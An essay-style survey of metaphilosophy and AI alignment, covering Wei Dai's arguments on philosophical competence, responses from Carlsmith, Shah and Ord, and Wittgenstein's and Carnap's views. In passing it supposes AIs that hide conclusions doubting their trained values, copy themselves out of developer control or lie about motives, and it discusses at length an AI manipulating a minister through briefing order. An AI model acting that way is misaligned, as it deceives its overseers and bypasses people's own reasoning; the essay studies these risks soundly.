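# Metaphilosophy and philosophical competence in minds that correct themselves

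## What metaphilosophy is and why a self-revising mind would need it

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what it aims at and how philosophical reasoning works. Academic philosophers have long asked these questions. Since about 2010, a small group of people who worry about artificial intelligence has asked them too, because people may one day hand decisions about the long-run future to a machine that revises its own beliefs and values. Whether that goes well depends partly on whether the machine can do philosophy, and nobody can yet write down what doing philosophy consists of.

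Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) gives an early example of a mind that is highly intelligent but incapable of philosophy. The example is a machine that maximizes expected utility. For each possible action, it multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Its probabilities start from a prior, the set of weights it assigns, before seeing any evidence, to every hypothesis it can consider. It then updates these weights by Bayes's rule. After evidence *e*, the weight of a hypothesis *h* is proportional to P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*), which is its old weight times the probability of *e* if *h* is true.

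Suppose this machinery is used to bet on coin tosses, with a prior that puts one half on the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and spreads the other half evenly over every possible bias. After 1,000 heads in a row, the probability of "always heads" is about 99.9 percent. A single tail reduces it to zero and moves all the weight to the other hypotheses, as it should. But suppose someone then alternates between a fair coin and a two-headed one every hundred tosses. The prior gave no weight to swapping, and zero multiplied by anything stays zero. The machine will settle on a single coin that lands heads about 75 percent of the time and keep betting on that basis forever, even against opponents who have worked out the pattern.

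Dai's machine has a much wider prior, the universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and more weight to shorter programs. It can handle swapped coins, but it gives zero weight from the start to any world that no program can compute. Dai claimed that such a machine could never realize that its prior is wrong or that Bayes's rule is the wrong rule in some situations. This is presumably because the machine would have to use its current prior to estimate the consequences of replacing it, and by that estimate the current prior would normally come out best.

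Human beings seem to have one. They began with no concept of probability, moved on to gambles and expected value, then to subjective probability, Bayes's rule and the universal prior, and then some of them began to suspect that the last items on the list were wrong or incomplete. (Dai thought this likely. He did not claim a proof.)

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) suggests that people can sometimes notice an out-of-distribution case, meaning a situation unlike those from which they learned their concepts, and feel confused when a Bayesian machine would carry on confidently. A commenter replied that a machine with a wide enough prior does much the same. After a thousand heads and then a tail, its probabilities spread out, and it explores more and bets less until it has learned more. The commenter is right about any surprise that the prior allows for. This response doesn't help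 with the swapped coins, where the machine's probabilities concentrate around 75 percent, so it grows more certain while remaining wrong.

It is hard to see how the ability to do philosophy helped our foraging ancestors, so it is puzzling that people have it. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggests that almost all minds may have the ability, with utility maximizers as rare exceptions, that evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else, or that humans may just have been lucky. Dai could not tell which explanation was right. The answer matters to anyone building a mind. If nearly all minds can do philosophy, a builder gets the ability without having to design it. If it came from a side effect or luck, a builder who doesn't know what produced it has no reason to expect it to appear again.

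### Correcting a sum, a belief and a standard

A self-correcting mind can find and repair errors in its own beliefs, values and methods of reasoning. A successor is a mind or civilization, usually an AI in this debate, that would take over decisions about the long-run future from present humans. The worry is about successors that can't correct themselves, or that can correct only some of their errors.

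The coin machine is a case of the latter. It can correct a calculation: if it slips while multiplying weights, it can redo the multiplication and compare. It can correct a belief, as it did when it dropped "always heads" at the first tail. Both corrections have a ground truth, an independent answer against which to check a judgement, in the rules of arithmetic or in the next toss. But the prior and Bayes's rule are the standard by which the machine judges its beliefs, and correcting a standard is a different sort of job. Somebody who keeps losing bets knows that something is off. They still have to decide what the losses are evidence of, and what would make one prior better than another, and more tosses will not settle that for them. This is where a mind needs philosophy in an obvious way. (Less obviously, it may need philosophy for some beliefs too, such as a belief about whether insects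 matter morally.)

The same goes for values. A machine that maximizes a fixed utility function has no reason to examine whether the function is the right one, and no answer would change what it maximizes.

Present AI systems are trained neural networks with no prior written out in advance, so the example does not describe them. Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) suggests how training might produce something similar. If developers train an AI to be highly certain that its values are right, it may suppress philosophical reasoning that would cast doubt on them, or conclude that its certainty is unjustified and hide the conclusion. It may also profess uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying that uncertainty to itself, which is likely to distort its reasoning about the values of AIs. Dai presents these as possibilities. Unlike an agent with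 the fixed prior, such an AI might be able to examine its standard but have learned not to.

Humans also correct themselves imperfectly. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai lists flaws that he thinks people must repair before they can safely build very powerful AIs. These include being bad at philosophy, not realizing it, and not understanding the nature of philosophy well enough to know, even in principle, how to fix many of the other flaws. He sees some hope because humanity has, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on such flaws over a very long time and might continue if nothing derails it. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who popularized the idea of a "long reflection" before irreversible choices, replied sympathetically but said he was not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The complaint is fair, because without some account of good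 philosophy to compare against, the diagnosis is hard to state and even harder to test on a machine.

Another commenter in the same discussion noted that correction often comes from other people, who can see blind spots they don't share. So the self-correcting mind in the definition may well be a society, and a civilization can correct itself even if few of its members do.

### Being good at philosophy and knowing how to teach it

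Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions. It is easily confused with metaphilosophical competence, which is the ability to work out how philosophy should be done, or how to teach or program it.

The distinction comes from a 2018 exchange. In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Alex Zhu used "metaphilosophical competence" for what he hoped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could specify formally through its mathematical research on decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. Dai objected to the term. He wrote that MIRI was doing philosophy and that its results might make an AI more rational in general, but that it could solve every open problem on its agenda and still be unable to build an AI competent at philosophy or metaphilosophy. Zhu agreed that he had been using the term for a mixture of rationality and philosophical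 competence, and added that he suspected the three abilities overlap, so that enough of any one brings the others with it.

He argued, roughly, that anyone who knows how to do philosophy can do it, and that a good enough philosopher will also be good at metaphilosophy, since it is a branch of philosophy. A good enough philosopher would also find out what it means to act rationally, and then act that way. Rationality leads back to philosophy, he argued, because philosophy is a kind of science whose data are very sparse and noisy intuitions about what concepts should mean.

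Dai found this plausible but thought the arguments for it were weak. Someone could discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently in their own head, which would give them metaphilosophical competence without much philosophical competence. The reverse is more familiar, since a person can be good at philosophy without knowing how they do it, just as most people speak their first language well but could not write its grammar. Dai granted that enough philosophical competence more likely than not brings metaphilosophical competence, though he thought competence might have several dimensions that do not rise together. He also imagined a simple robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker. It could explain what rationality requires without acting rationally. And if intuitions are the data, a rational mind with poor intuitions would do poor philosophy.

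The gaps matter for the minds that people will have to deal with, though Zhu may be right about minds at the far end of the scale. An AI can be an excellent forecaster and a poor philosopher, and builders who are good at philosophy may be unable to pass that skill on to the AIs they build.

### Writing philosophy down or borrowing the philosophers

Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) sorts the ways a builder could pass on philosophical competence by what the builder has to understand. One option is to solve all the philosophical problems beforehand and code in the answers. But human philosophers make slow progress, and the builder would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the machine will meet, "from now until the end of the universe". Some are foreseeable, such as how an agent should reason if others can copy it, or if its whole picture of what the world is made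 of changes, but nobody knows what the others are.

The other two options give the machine a way to find answers. In the white-box approach, people understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as a procedure that a machine can follow. In the black-box approach, the machine imitates, simulates or consults human philosophers, and nobody needs a theory of what those philosophers do. A language model that learns from philosophers' writings falls under the black-box heading. Dai allowed for mixtures, and also for the possibility that any superintelligence becomes philosophical by itself, though he saw no way to be confident of that in advance. (He later drew up a longer list of five routes to a good outcome.)

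The black box is attractive because it needs no breakthrough. But it is hard to test or debug something one does not understand, and the designs Dai had in mind in 2013 carried a further risk. They directed the machine toward the conclusions that simulated humans would reach after long thought. The machine would first need enormous power to run such a simulation, so it would be powerful before it was wise, and nobody could safely test it at a small scale.

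One commenter thought this could be managed if people developed the brain simulations themselves and tested them in the ordinary way. The AI would then only have to protect the box and care about its output, and engineers could check that on simpler boxes. Dai conceded that he had misread the proposal. His remaining doubt was that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before faithful copies of brains.

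Dai called the white box possibly the most promising approach, but on rather thin grounds. Hardly anyone had tried it, so there was no strong evidence that it was impossibly hard. He was not optimistic. The goal is at least fairly clear. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he described it as understanding "doing philosophy" at least as well as people now understand doing mathematics or doing science. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that combines the universal prior with Bayes's rule. Dai pointed out in reply to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Solomonoff induction uses the same prior and rule that the machine in his 2010 example could not question, so even the best formal account of science leaves out the kind of thinking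 that led people to doubt it.

Others have attempted parts of a white box. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, proposes definitions of philosophy and wisdom and a tentative formalization. It treats the lack of such definitions as the main obstacle to working on philosophy at a larger scale and to automating it.

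### The question since 2010

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, the first statement of the problem, argued that building a safe and beneficial AI seems to require people to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the outstanding problems in philosophy, and to do it within decades. Dai thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least that people had spent less effort on it. The post drew 266 comments on LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate has taken place, many of them arguments over what "philosophy" means.

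Thirteen years later he was asking where everybody was. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) traces his own route: science at ten, the philosophy of science at fifteen, then probability theory, decision theory and, at about thirty-five, metaphilosophy. Each step was a question about where the previous subject came from, and each, he estimated, left behind 90 to 99 percent of his fellow travellers. By forty-five he was making little progress alone and found virtually nobody else interested in metaphilosophy or in making AIs philosophically competent, even as money and talent flowed into other parts of AI safety. (Academic metaphilosophy went on as before. He was looking for people who wanted to understand philosophical reasoning as a whole, or build it into machines.)

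He described four people he knew, without naming them. One expected the first advanced AI to gain a big lead and then leave philosophical questions to uploaded humans. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but was better suited to different work. None of the four was working on the problem, though four acquaintances are too few to show how common that is.

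The longest reply came from someone who cared about the subject but had decided not to work on it. This commenter argued that metaphilosophy is so broad that thinking hard enough about anything leads to it, which is usually a sign of confusion. In the commenter's view, people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regularly checking it against reality, and building a company would clear up more philosophical confusion than sitting and thinking. The commenter also said that AI might kill everyone first, and that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences.

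Dai asked for examples of philosophical questions that people had cleared up by founding companies. The commenter answered that doing so had helped with practical decisions and with understanding his own values. Contact with reality is useful but not enough, as the swapped coins show, because the machine gets feedback at every toss and misreads all of it. Dai agreed that there might be no correct method of doing philosophy and wished more people would study the possibility. Another participant argued against the sceptic that if there is no right way to do philosophy, people have to decide which ways they endorse before they delegate to something smarter, since no amount of intelligence will find the answer for them. The sceptic called this position reasonable and said that the best way to support it was to gain more time.

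They disagreed about urgency. From a selfish point of view, Dai feared everyone dying a bit less than surviving into a dystopia run by an AI that is aligned in some narrow technical sense.

A few more people have since taken up metaphilosophy. In November 2025 Dai still included it in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his list of problems he had tried to make visible to researchers and decision-makers. In January 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith devoted an essay to the subject, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, in his series on AI alignment. He aims for AIs that do the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct, which is a more modest goal than solving metaphilosophy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's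 Bulldog, who thinks AIs are reasonably likely to become good at philosophy. The main obstacle it identifies is that nobody can generally verify a philosophical answer. In June Forethought released *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai on whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. A later Forethought episode discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work above one's own level.

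## The argument that a good future depends on hard philosophy

Metaphilosophy would matter little to AI safety if people could reach a good future without settling much philosophy. Dai gave his reasons for thinking they can't in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), a post of only a few paragraphs. He didn't number the steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. A good long-term future requires getting many philosophical questions right.
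2. Those questions are hard for people to answer.
3. A civilization with advanced AI has only a few known routes to answering them.
4. Something is likely to go wrong on each route, because AI developers compete, people coordinate badly, and human judgement is itself unreliable in new situations.

On this argument, the target AI has to hit is smaller than it might appear. Engineers could build an AI that does exactly what its owners want, and the owners could then use it to fill a galaxy with digital minds without knowing whether those minds suffer.

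### Five routes and what can go wrong on them

Dai began with three routes, similar to the three approaches he described in 2013. If people try to solve all the important problems in advance, philosophers will probably be too slow.

The white-box approach, which requires solving metaphilosophy, may also take too long. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, Dai wrote that it may take at least several decades, judging from fields such as meta-ethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

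*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives reasons to doubt the black-box approach, in which ordinary machine learning would pick up philosophical reasoning from humans. Philosophers publish their arguments, but there is little data on how they come up with them, and every argument they meet may change how they judge the next in ways nobody can observe. A system trained on the published arguments might do well at first but, after a long chain of thought, reach quite different conclusions from the ones humans would reach.

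Other people later suggested two more routes, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. One is the long reflection, in which humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs. Dai thought it fairly likely that this would take at least a hundred years, which he considered much the same as the longer periods for planning purposes. The whole world would have to agree to stop and keep to the agreement for generations.

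The other relies on corrigible AIs, which defer to their users and accept correction from them. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs protect them and obtain a fair share of the universe for them until they have solved the problems. This works only if there are enough such users and if everyone's ignorance doesn't cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai's main doubt was whether the users' values would survive. An AI might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adjust, or, while sincerely trying to help, produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Somebody else's AI might produce such an argument on purpose.

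### Are the premises true?

One commenter objected to the premise that only a few routes exist, saying that outside mathematics, claims of the form "there are only N ways" to do something usually show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways people had come up with so far, and that if a long search finds only difficult approaches, this is some evidence that the problem is difficult. The commenter agreed and gave the example of physicists who, after their success with other forces, expected to produce a quantum theory of gravity soon but were still stuck half a century later.

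The same commenter also gave an example that supports the opposite view. A mathematical defect in theories of the electromagnetic kind led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years, yet quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics with the defect unresolved. AI safety might likewise make adequate progress while philosophical problems remain unsolved. But physicists could keep using a flawed theory because its predictions kept coming true, and it is much less clear what would reassure people using a flawed theory of consciousness.

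Another proposal added a sixth route, in which AI makes the philosophical problems themselves easier. The early examples were Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played a game of cooperation and betrayal against each other, and Daniel Dennett's use of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, to think about free will. One sceptic replied that these made existing ideas clear to more people but made no progress on the underlying questions.

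Whether the first premise is true depends on how good a future has to be to count as good. The commenter William_S distinguished a pretty good future, in which human descendants live happy lives, from an optimal one, which would also take up stranger opportunities that Dai had written about, such as influencing universes bigger or richer than ours. William_S suspected that only the optimal future needs thousands of years of philosophy. Dai granted a significant chance that people will get lucky, for instance because influencing other universes turns out to be impossible or not worthwhile, but he didn't want to rely on luck when the aim is to minimize existential risk. William_S then accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, since a lot of value is at stake, but not as a reason to think a pretty good future is doomed without it.

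This seems right for questions about other universes. It is less convincing for the question of whether digital minds can suffer, because a mistake there could make the future terrible. Dai also pointed out that the corruption of human values threatens the pretty good future too.

People might also avoid having to agree on the answers by dividing up the universe and letting everyone do as they like with their share. One commenter objected that people might be horrified by what others do with theirs, and suggested that nobody should settle philosophical questions irreversibly and that different groups should live by different answers for limited periods. This would forgo an astronomical amount of value if one of the answers is right, but it would avoid locking in a wrong one. In June 2026 Dai discussed with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought whether a good future requires philosophical convergence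 or whether well-designed institutions are enough.

Little in the premises is specific to AI. Another participant in the 2019 discussion said the root of the problem is that humans generalize poorly to new moral situations, which progress of any kind keeps producing. Dai said he would still be quite concerned in a world without AI, but that moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology in such a world.

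### Could deferential AIs solve metaphilosophy?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the post for his newsletter, was most hopeful about deferential AIs. He expected that if engineers solve alignment and enough overseers of AIs care about philosophical questions, those overseers will eventually get the questions answered. He saw deliberate manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, and therefore one for policy to address. Accidental corruption seemed manageable to him because overseers who worried about it would tell their AIs, and a deferential AI would take care to avoid it.

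Dai replied that competition will probably make AIs defer to whoever buys them, so ordinary users would have to be cautious too. If the AIs defer to the companies instead, a few people gain tremendous power, which is itself corrupting. In a fast-moving world, an AI would also need to ask its overseer about many things, and the questions themselves might change the overseer's values.

Shah asked why the overseer and the AI could not then work on metaphilosophy together, since an AI's help should only make it easier. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AIs reach human level, the AIs probably won't be able to help much, especially compared with how much they will speed up technology.

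Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AIs, starting work on it now will not change that. He also saw no argument that AIs would be unable to help because people had not tried first. Dai's worry holds only if AI widens the gap between technological and philosophical progress faster than it would have widened anyway, and Shah doubted that it would. He expected AIs to have roughly the human mix of abilities, because developers seemed to be producing them in a way that resembles how humans came about, and he noted that the internet has plenty of philosophy for them to learn from.

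Dai guessed that there is at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing. More importantly, scientists have experiments to tell them when they are wrong, so developers can push AIs much harder in science without getting bad results. Developers may also neglect philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability. Shah thought this last point described only a continuation of the present imbalance. He admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter, but he remained optimistic. Dai accepted that AIs might acquire philosophical ability as mysteriously as humans did, but he wondered how anyone would then know whether the AIs were helping.

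Shah was right that a problem's difficulty is not by itself a reason to start on it early. Dai gave a better reason, though more briefly. If AIs corrupt people's values before anyone has found a safer design, probably nobody will reverse the damage, presumably because people with corrupted values won't see anything wrong. Early work therefore has some value even if AIs would later do the same work faster. When Dai and Moorhouse discussed in 2026 whether AIs' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science, the question was still open.

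### Taking the next steps well

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, agrees with much of this. He thinks a good future probably needs the right answers about consciousness, ethics and how agents should make decisions, and that early superintelligences will have to put people on a path toward them. But he denies that people must solve these questions now, or "meta-solve" them, by which he means being confident about what a solution would look like or what procedure would produce one. He writes that "we need to take the next few steps well", but that people don't have to know the whole path or where it leads. He adds that people have always been in this position.

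On this view, the task is to build AIs that follow instructions, do not go rogue, and strengthen whatever in civilization is best at dealing with later problems. Carlsmith thinks some writers on alignment have asked for too much, as if the aim were to do one thing with AI and then know that the future will be good. An AI needs a nearly perfect idea of honesty if it will reshape the universe to fit that idea, but a rougher one is enough if it only avoids lying while it does other work.

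Carlsmith also thinks that most philosophical mistakes are survivable. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, without disaster. Stranger cases also often matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make them unsure also make it less like the things they cared about. And no one needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its developer's control or lie about its motives. He considers a philosophical error existential only if it leads people permanently down the wrong path.

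This considerably weakens the third and fourth premises. People can proceed without seeing the whole route, as long as each step leaves them able to take the next one. But they have to recognize which steps are irreversible, and that can itself require philosophy. For example, the seemingly practical question of whether it is safe to create a billion digital workers who may have interests also depends on what people would owe them and whether anyone could later switch them off.

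Dai replied on 30 January 2026, asking what happens if AIs become more competent than humans in most areas but lag behind or go wrong in philosophy. It seemed to him that by then it would be too late to stop. He later noticed a narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand what this implies for strategy. He expected AIs to lack this strategic competence by default as well, but thought it might be easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

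### When asking a question already influences the answer

Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. He thinks that people, on reflection, care a great deal about whether others are manipulating them, and that a world where AIs systematically manipulate humans would therefore be an existential catastrophe. But people have a poor understanding of what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. Highly capable AIs will also face cases far outside human experience, because they will be able to predict and control people's responses much better than parents can with their children or advertisers can with their customers.

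In many other cases, an AI that is unsure what people want can ask them. Here it may be unable to, because the situation is too complicated for a human to follow or because there is no time. The AI may also foresee that a person's answer will depend on how it words the question.

Suppose a minister asks an AI to brief her on a treaty that would divide up the resources of the solar system. The AI predicts that she will sign if the briefing begins with the danger of war, and refuse if it begins with the claims of future generations. Both briefings would be accurate and complete. The AI could ask her which she would prefer, but it can predict how its description of them will affect her choice. It could give her both, but she will read one first. Tossing a coin would stop it from steering toward a particular result, but it would still have chosen the two briefings, and whether she signs would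 depend on the coin. If it declines to help, she will decide based on what she has heard elsewhere, possibly from another country's AI.

An instruction given in advance helps a little. She might have told the AI always to put the most important considerations first, but she still has to decide which ones those are. The AI could try to predict what she would say after thinking about it for a year, but it would then have to choose which books she reads and whom she talks to during that year, and those choices raise the same difficulty.

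So the AI has no neutral option. To act well, it needs a view about which influences work through a person's ability to weigh reasons and which bypass it, and it must extend that view to cases nobody has considered. Human advisers face a milder version of this problem because they rarely know in advance which order of paragraphs will determine the reader's decision. They can aim to be fair and leave the rest to the reader, but an AI that knows what the reader will decide after each draft can't do this in the same way.

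The difficulty depends on how capable the AI is and how much people rely on it. The minister could have human staff write her briefing, or use a weaker AI that cannot model her so closely. Either precaution would mean losing some of the help people want from advanced AI, and neither works if a rival's AI is already talking to her. Dai has argued that attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether a target has adopted the beliefs they wanted, so AIs can readily learn to manipulate, whereas nobody has a comparable way to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. One defence he suggested to Shah was to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

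Carlsmith would like to first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for work that requires no delicate philosophy. They could then help with harder matters, such as rules for settling space. But people can't put off the problem of manipulation as they might put off space policy, because they will be talking to advanced AIs throughout the first stage, and most of those AIs will be able to manipulate them. He thinks honesty may raise similar problems, and so may decision theory, since an AI that reasons wrongly about threats and bargaining could cause a catastrophe in a conflict.

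One reader of the essay called a world where the manipulation example is a real problem "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether Carlsmith thought a pause would be ideal but impossible.

### The Long Self-Correction

Dai wants an AI pause, but thinks the word "pause" leaves out its purpose. In July 2026 he proposed *The Long (Self-)Correction* as an alternative to both the AI pause and the long reflection. "Reflection" suggests that humans mainly lack time to think, and would be ready to build powerful AIs once they had thought for longer, or once aligned AIs had done the thinking for them. Dai thinks humans aren't yet safe as builders or overseers of such AIs, or as the people whose values the AIs adopt.

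He lists eight human flaws. Besides their weakness in philosophy, humans are bad at long-term strategy and have no workable moral framework, since all the main ethical theories have serious problems. In practice, their morality is a kind of status game, which in most places gives no credit for careful thought. They strongly want power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, yet almost nobody mentions this when planning the future. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophy easily mislead them. Finally, they fail to see how these problems fit together and become too hopeful about partial solutions, such as making AIs obedient or ensuring that the right people win the race to build them.

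Dai chose flaws that seemed hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced human intelligence. He left out others, including poor large-scale coordination, which one critic considered the main obstacle. The same critic warned that the status game might serve a purpose, because a society that gave its highest honours to reflection might get little done, and institutions may depend on people deferring to them even when the institutions do mediocre work.

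Ord endorsed both the proposal and the long reflection. He described them as parts of the same thing, with Dai's list as a guide to what people would have to put right along the way. His own version gives scientific knowledge a larger role, because people also need to know what is physically possible and what would be lost with each irreversible step. He and Dai both take hope from past moral progress. Ord pointed to three thousand years of it, often made in difficult conditions and with very few people free to think about such things. He thinks people should succeed if they remove the traps in which the process could get stuck and give it enough time. Ideally he would allow thousands of years. He has calculated an upper limit of millions of years, after which delay begins to take away an appreciable fraction of the future.

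Ord and Dai disagree about when humanity would be secure. Ord would deal with the present dangers and build good defences against new ones before humanity turns to reflection. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure that early, because its own flaws could send the reflection off course or lead people to end it too soon out of shared overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he is wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, which could itself become a trap.

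It is hard to say how much we can infer from the historical record. Dai calls the progress mysterious. A commenter offered a less encouraging explanation, in which machines made slavery less useful to the rich and video made it riskier to behave badly in public, while most people's motives changed little. If that is right, further improvement depends on how technology changes incentives next, and waiting a long time would not guarantee it. Dai doesn't claim that it would, and he wanted a name for the process that suggests it could fail.

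### How much philosophy a successor needs

How long people would have to wait depends partly on how good at philosophy a successor has to be. Weak philosophical competence is the ability to reason about complex questions that have empirical answers but can't be tested yet, where a clear framework improves predictions. Strong philosophical competence extends to all philosophical questions, including those in meta-ethics that seem to have no empirical answer.

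There is a decent case that AIs will have weak competence before they become strongly superintelligent. Weak competence is useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it by giving AIs problems that call for philosophical reasoning but whose answers the developers already know. It may also be enough for AIs that help design safer AIs. To judge whether a new system would do something that its users, if well informed, would regard as terrible, such an AI has to predict what the system would do and how those users would react.

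The manipulation case makes that last step look less secure. Deciding what counts as "well informed" can take a good deal of strong philosophy. The minister reacts one way after the first briefing and another way after the second, and predicting both reactions doesn't settle which is the informed one. Weak competence is enough when every reasonable way of informing people leads them to the same verdict, as it would if an AI planned to kill them. When the verdicts differ, someone has to judge between the ways of informing people.

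How much philosophical competence an AI needs depends on its job. An AI that checks software for flaws needs hardly any, and one that helps to design its successors may need only weak competence most of the time. An AI that takes over decisions about what to do with the universe needs strong competence, or at least the ability to recognize the hard questions and the sense to leave them open.

People also disagree about what to measure competence against. Some compare the AI with political leaders, who often make bad decisions. By that standard, an AI that reasons about ethics at least as well as the best human philosophers, and is more honest and less selfish than a typical politician, would be an improvement. Others use an absolute standard, under which the AI must be good enough to avoid a permanent mistake.

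A simple calculation shows when the difference matters. Suppose that humans get an irreversible decision right 90 percent of the time, an AI gets it right 99 percent of the time, and each decision is independent of the others. If humans would face one such decision in a decade, they have a 90 percent chance of getting through the decade without a mistake. If the AI speeds things up so much that it faces a hundred in that time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, which is worse than the humans' chance even though the AI is more reliable on each decision. But if the hundred decisions would have come even without the AI, humans would have less than a one in thirty thousand chance of getting them all right, and it would be foolish not to use the AI.

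The comparative standard therefore suits a world in which the fast decisions are inevitable. Ord rejects that assumption. He envisioned the long reflection happening before superintelligence, partly because he thinks people don't have to take the risk of building it. In an ideally managed world, he thinks, they would develop many narrower and safer tools instead, and delay only the most radical technologies and choices until they understood them.

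The figures also depend on the AI's errors being independent, which they might not be. Thousands of copies of one system would share the same blind spots, whereas people with different blind spots can sometimes correct each other. Human approval may also be a poor guide. A later Forethought episode discussed the possibility that developers could lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral reasoning that strikes humans as weird. An AI trained that way could match the best philosophers of 2026 on every question they know how to judge and still share mistakes that those philosophers would have found given another century.

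## Whether philosophy aims at truth or at clarity

Anyone who says that a philosopher or an AI has made a philosophical mistake assumes that there was something to get right. Surveys show that philosophers disagree about what that is. On the truth-tracking view, philosophy aims at true answers and its methods can reach them. On the clarificatory view, philosophy removes confusion or improves understanding but doesn't discover new truths. Others hold that philosophers mostly extend concepts to new cases, some of which have no uniquely correct answer.

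A puzzle about personal identity shows how far apart these views are. Suppose a machine scans Anna, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Berlin and one in Lima. Both remember her childhood and intend to keep her promises. If the machine had built only the Berlin copy, many people would say that Anna had travelled to Berlin. By the same reasoning, she has also travelled to Lima. But if Anna is both women, then they are one person, which they can't be, since one may be asleep while the other is awake. So at most one of them is Anna, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. If neither is Anna, then building the Lima copy somehow prevented her from surviving in Berlin.

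### Making the problem go away

Ludwig Wittgenstein defended the clarificatory view in both of his main books, which otherwise differ greatly. In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) he assigned all true propositions to the natural sciences, leaving none for philosophy. He described philosophy as the activity of making thoughts logically clear, which results in clearer propositions rather than new ones.

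By the time he wrote *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein had given up the idea of a perfectly precise logical order beneath ordinary language. He now thought he had demanded that order without finding it. But he still held that philosophical problems aren't empirical. In his view, having such a problem is like being lost, and people solve it by arranging what they already know until they see how their own words mislead them. Complete clarity would make the problem disappear, and the real discovery would be one that let him stop doing philosophy when he wanted to.

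Wittgenstein discussed cases rather like Anna's. He imagined a man who on even days remembers only earlier even days, and on odd days only earlier odd ones, and asked whether two people share the body. He thought it neither right nor wrong to say so. People recognise one another by looks, memories and character together, and in ordinary life these nearly always point to the same person. When they don't, the ordinary use of "person" no longer settles what to say, and people can choose among several ways of extending it.

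On this approach, everybody already knows the facts about Anna: when the machine scanned her, where the two women are and what they remember. The philosopher succeeds when people stop feeling that a fact is missing, although they have learned nothing new about either woman. It would be a mistake to keep searching for that fact, or to invent a soul that must have gone to one city or the other.

Rudolf Carnap explained more formally how such questions arise. Ordinary grammar lets people construct sentences that look like statements but have no meaning. In *Elimination of Pseudoproblems from the Theory of Knowledge*, he argued that this had seriously harmed philosophy, for example in the dispute between realism and idealism over whether the external world is real.

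Carnap's later essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) distinguishes two kinds of question about what exists. To talk about numbers, people adopt a linguistic framework, which is a set of new expressions with rules for using them. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, and the rules of the framework settle it. "Are there really numbers?", asked about the framework as a whole, is an external question. Carnap thought nobody had given it a clear meaning as a question of fact, and that it makes sense only as a practical question about whether to adopt number talk. The answer then depends on how simple, efficient and fruitful such talk is.

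Carnap gave physics as an example. Every measurement yields a rational number, a ratio of two whole numbers, so no experiment could force physicists to use any other kind of number for positions in space. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not rational, and geometry would become very complicated without such numbers. This is a good reason to adopt the real numbers, but on Carnap's account it is not evidence that they exist.

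Lawmakers could deal with Anna in the same way, by ruling that each copy inherits all of her debts, half of them, or none. Once they have chosen, a court can answer the internal question of whether the woman in Lima owes the bank money. The question of which rule matches real identity, apart from any framework, would be a pseudo-question. Some rules are still better than others, because if neither copy inherits the debts, anyone can escape a mortgage by using the machine.

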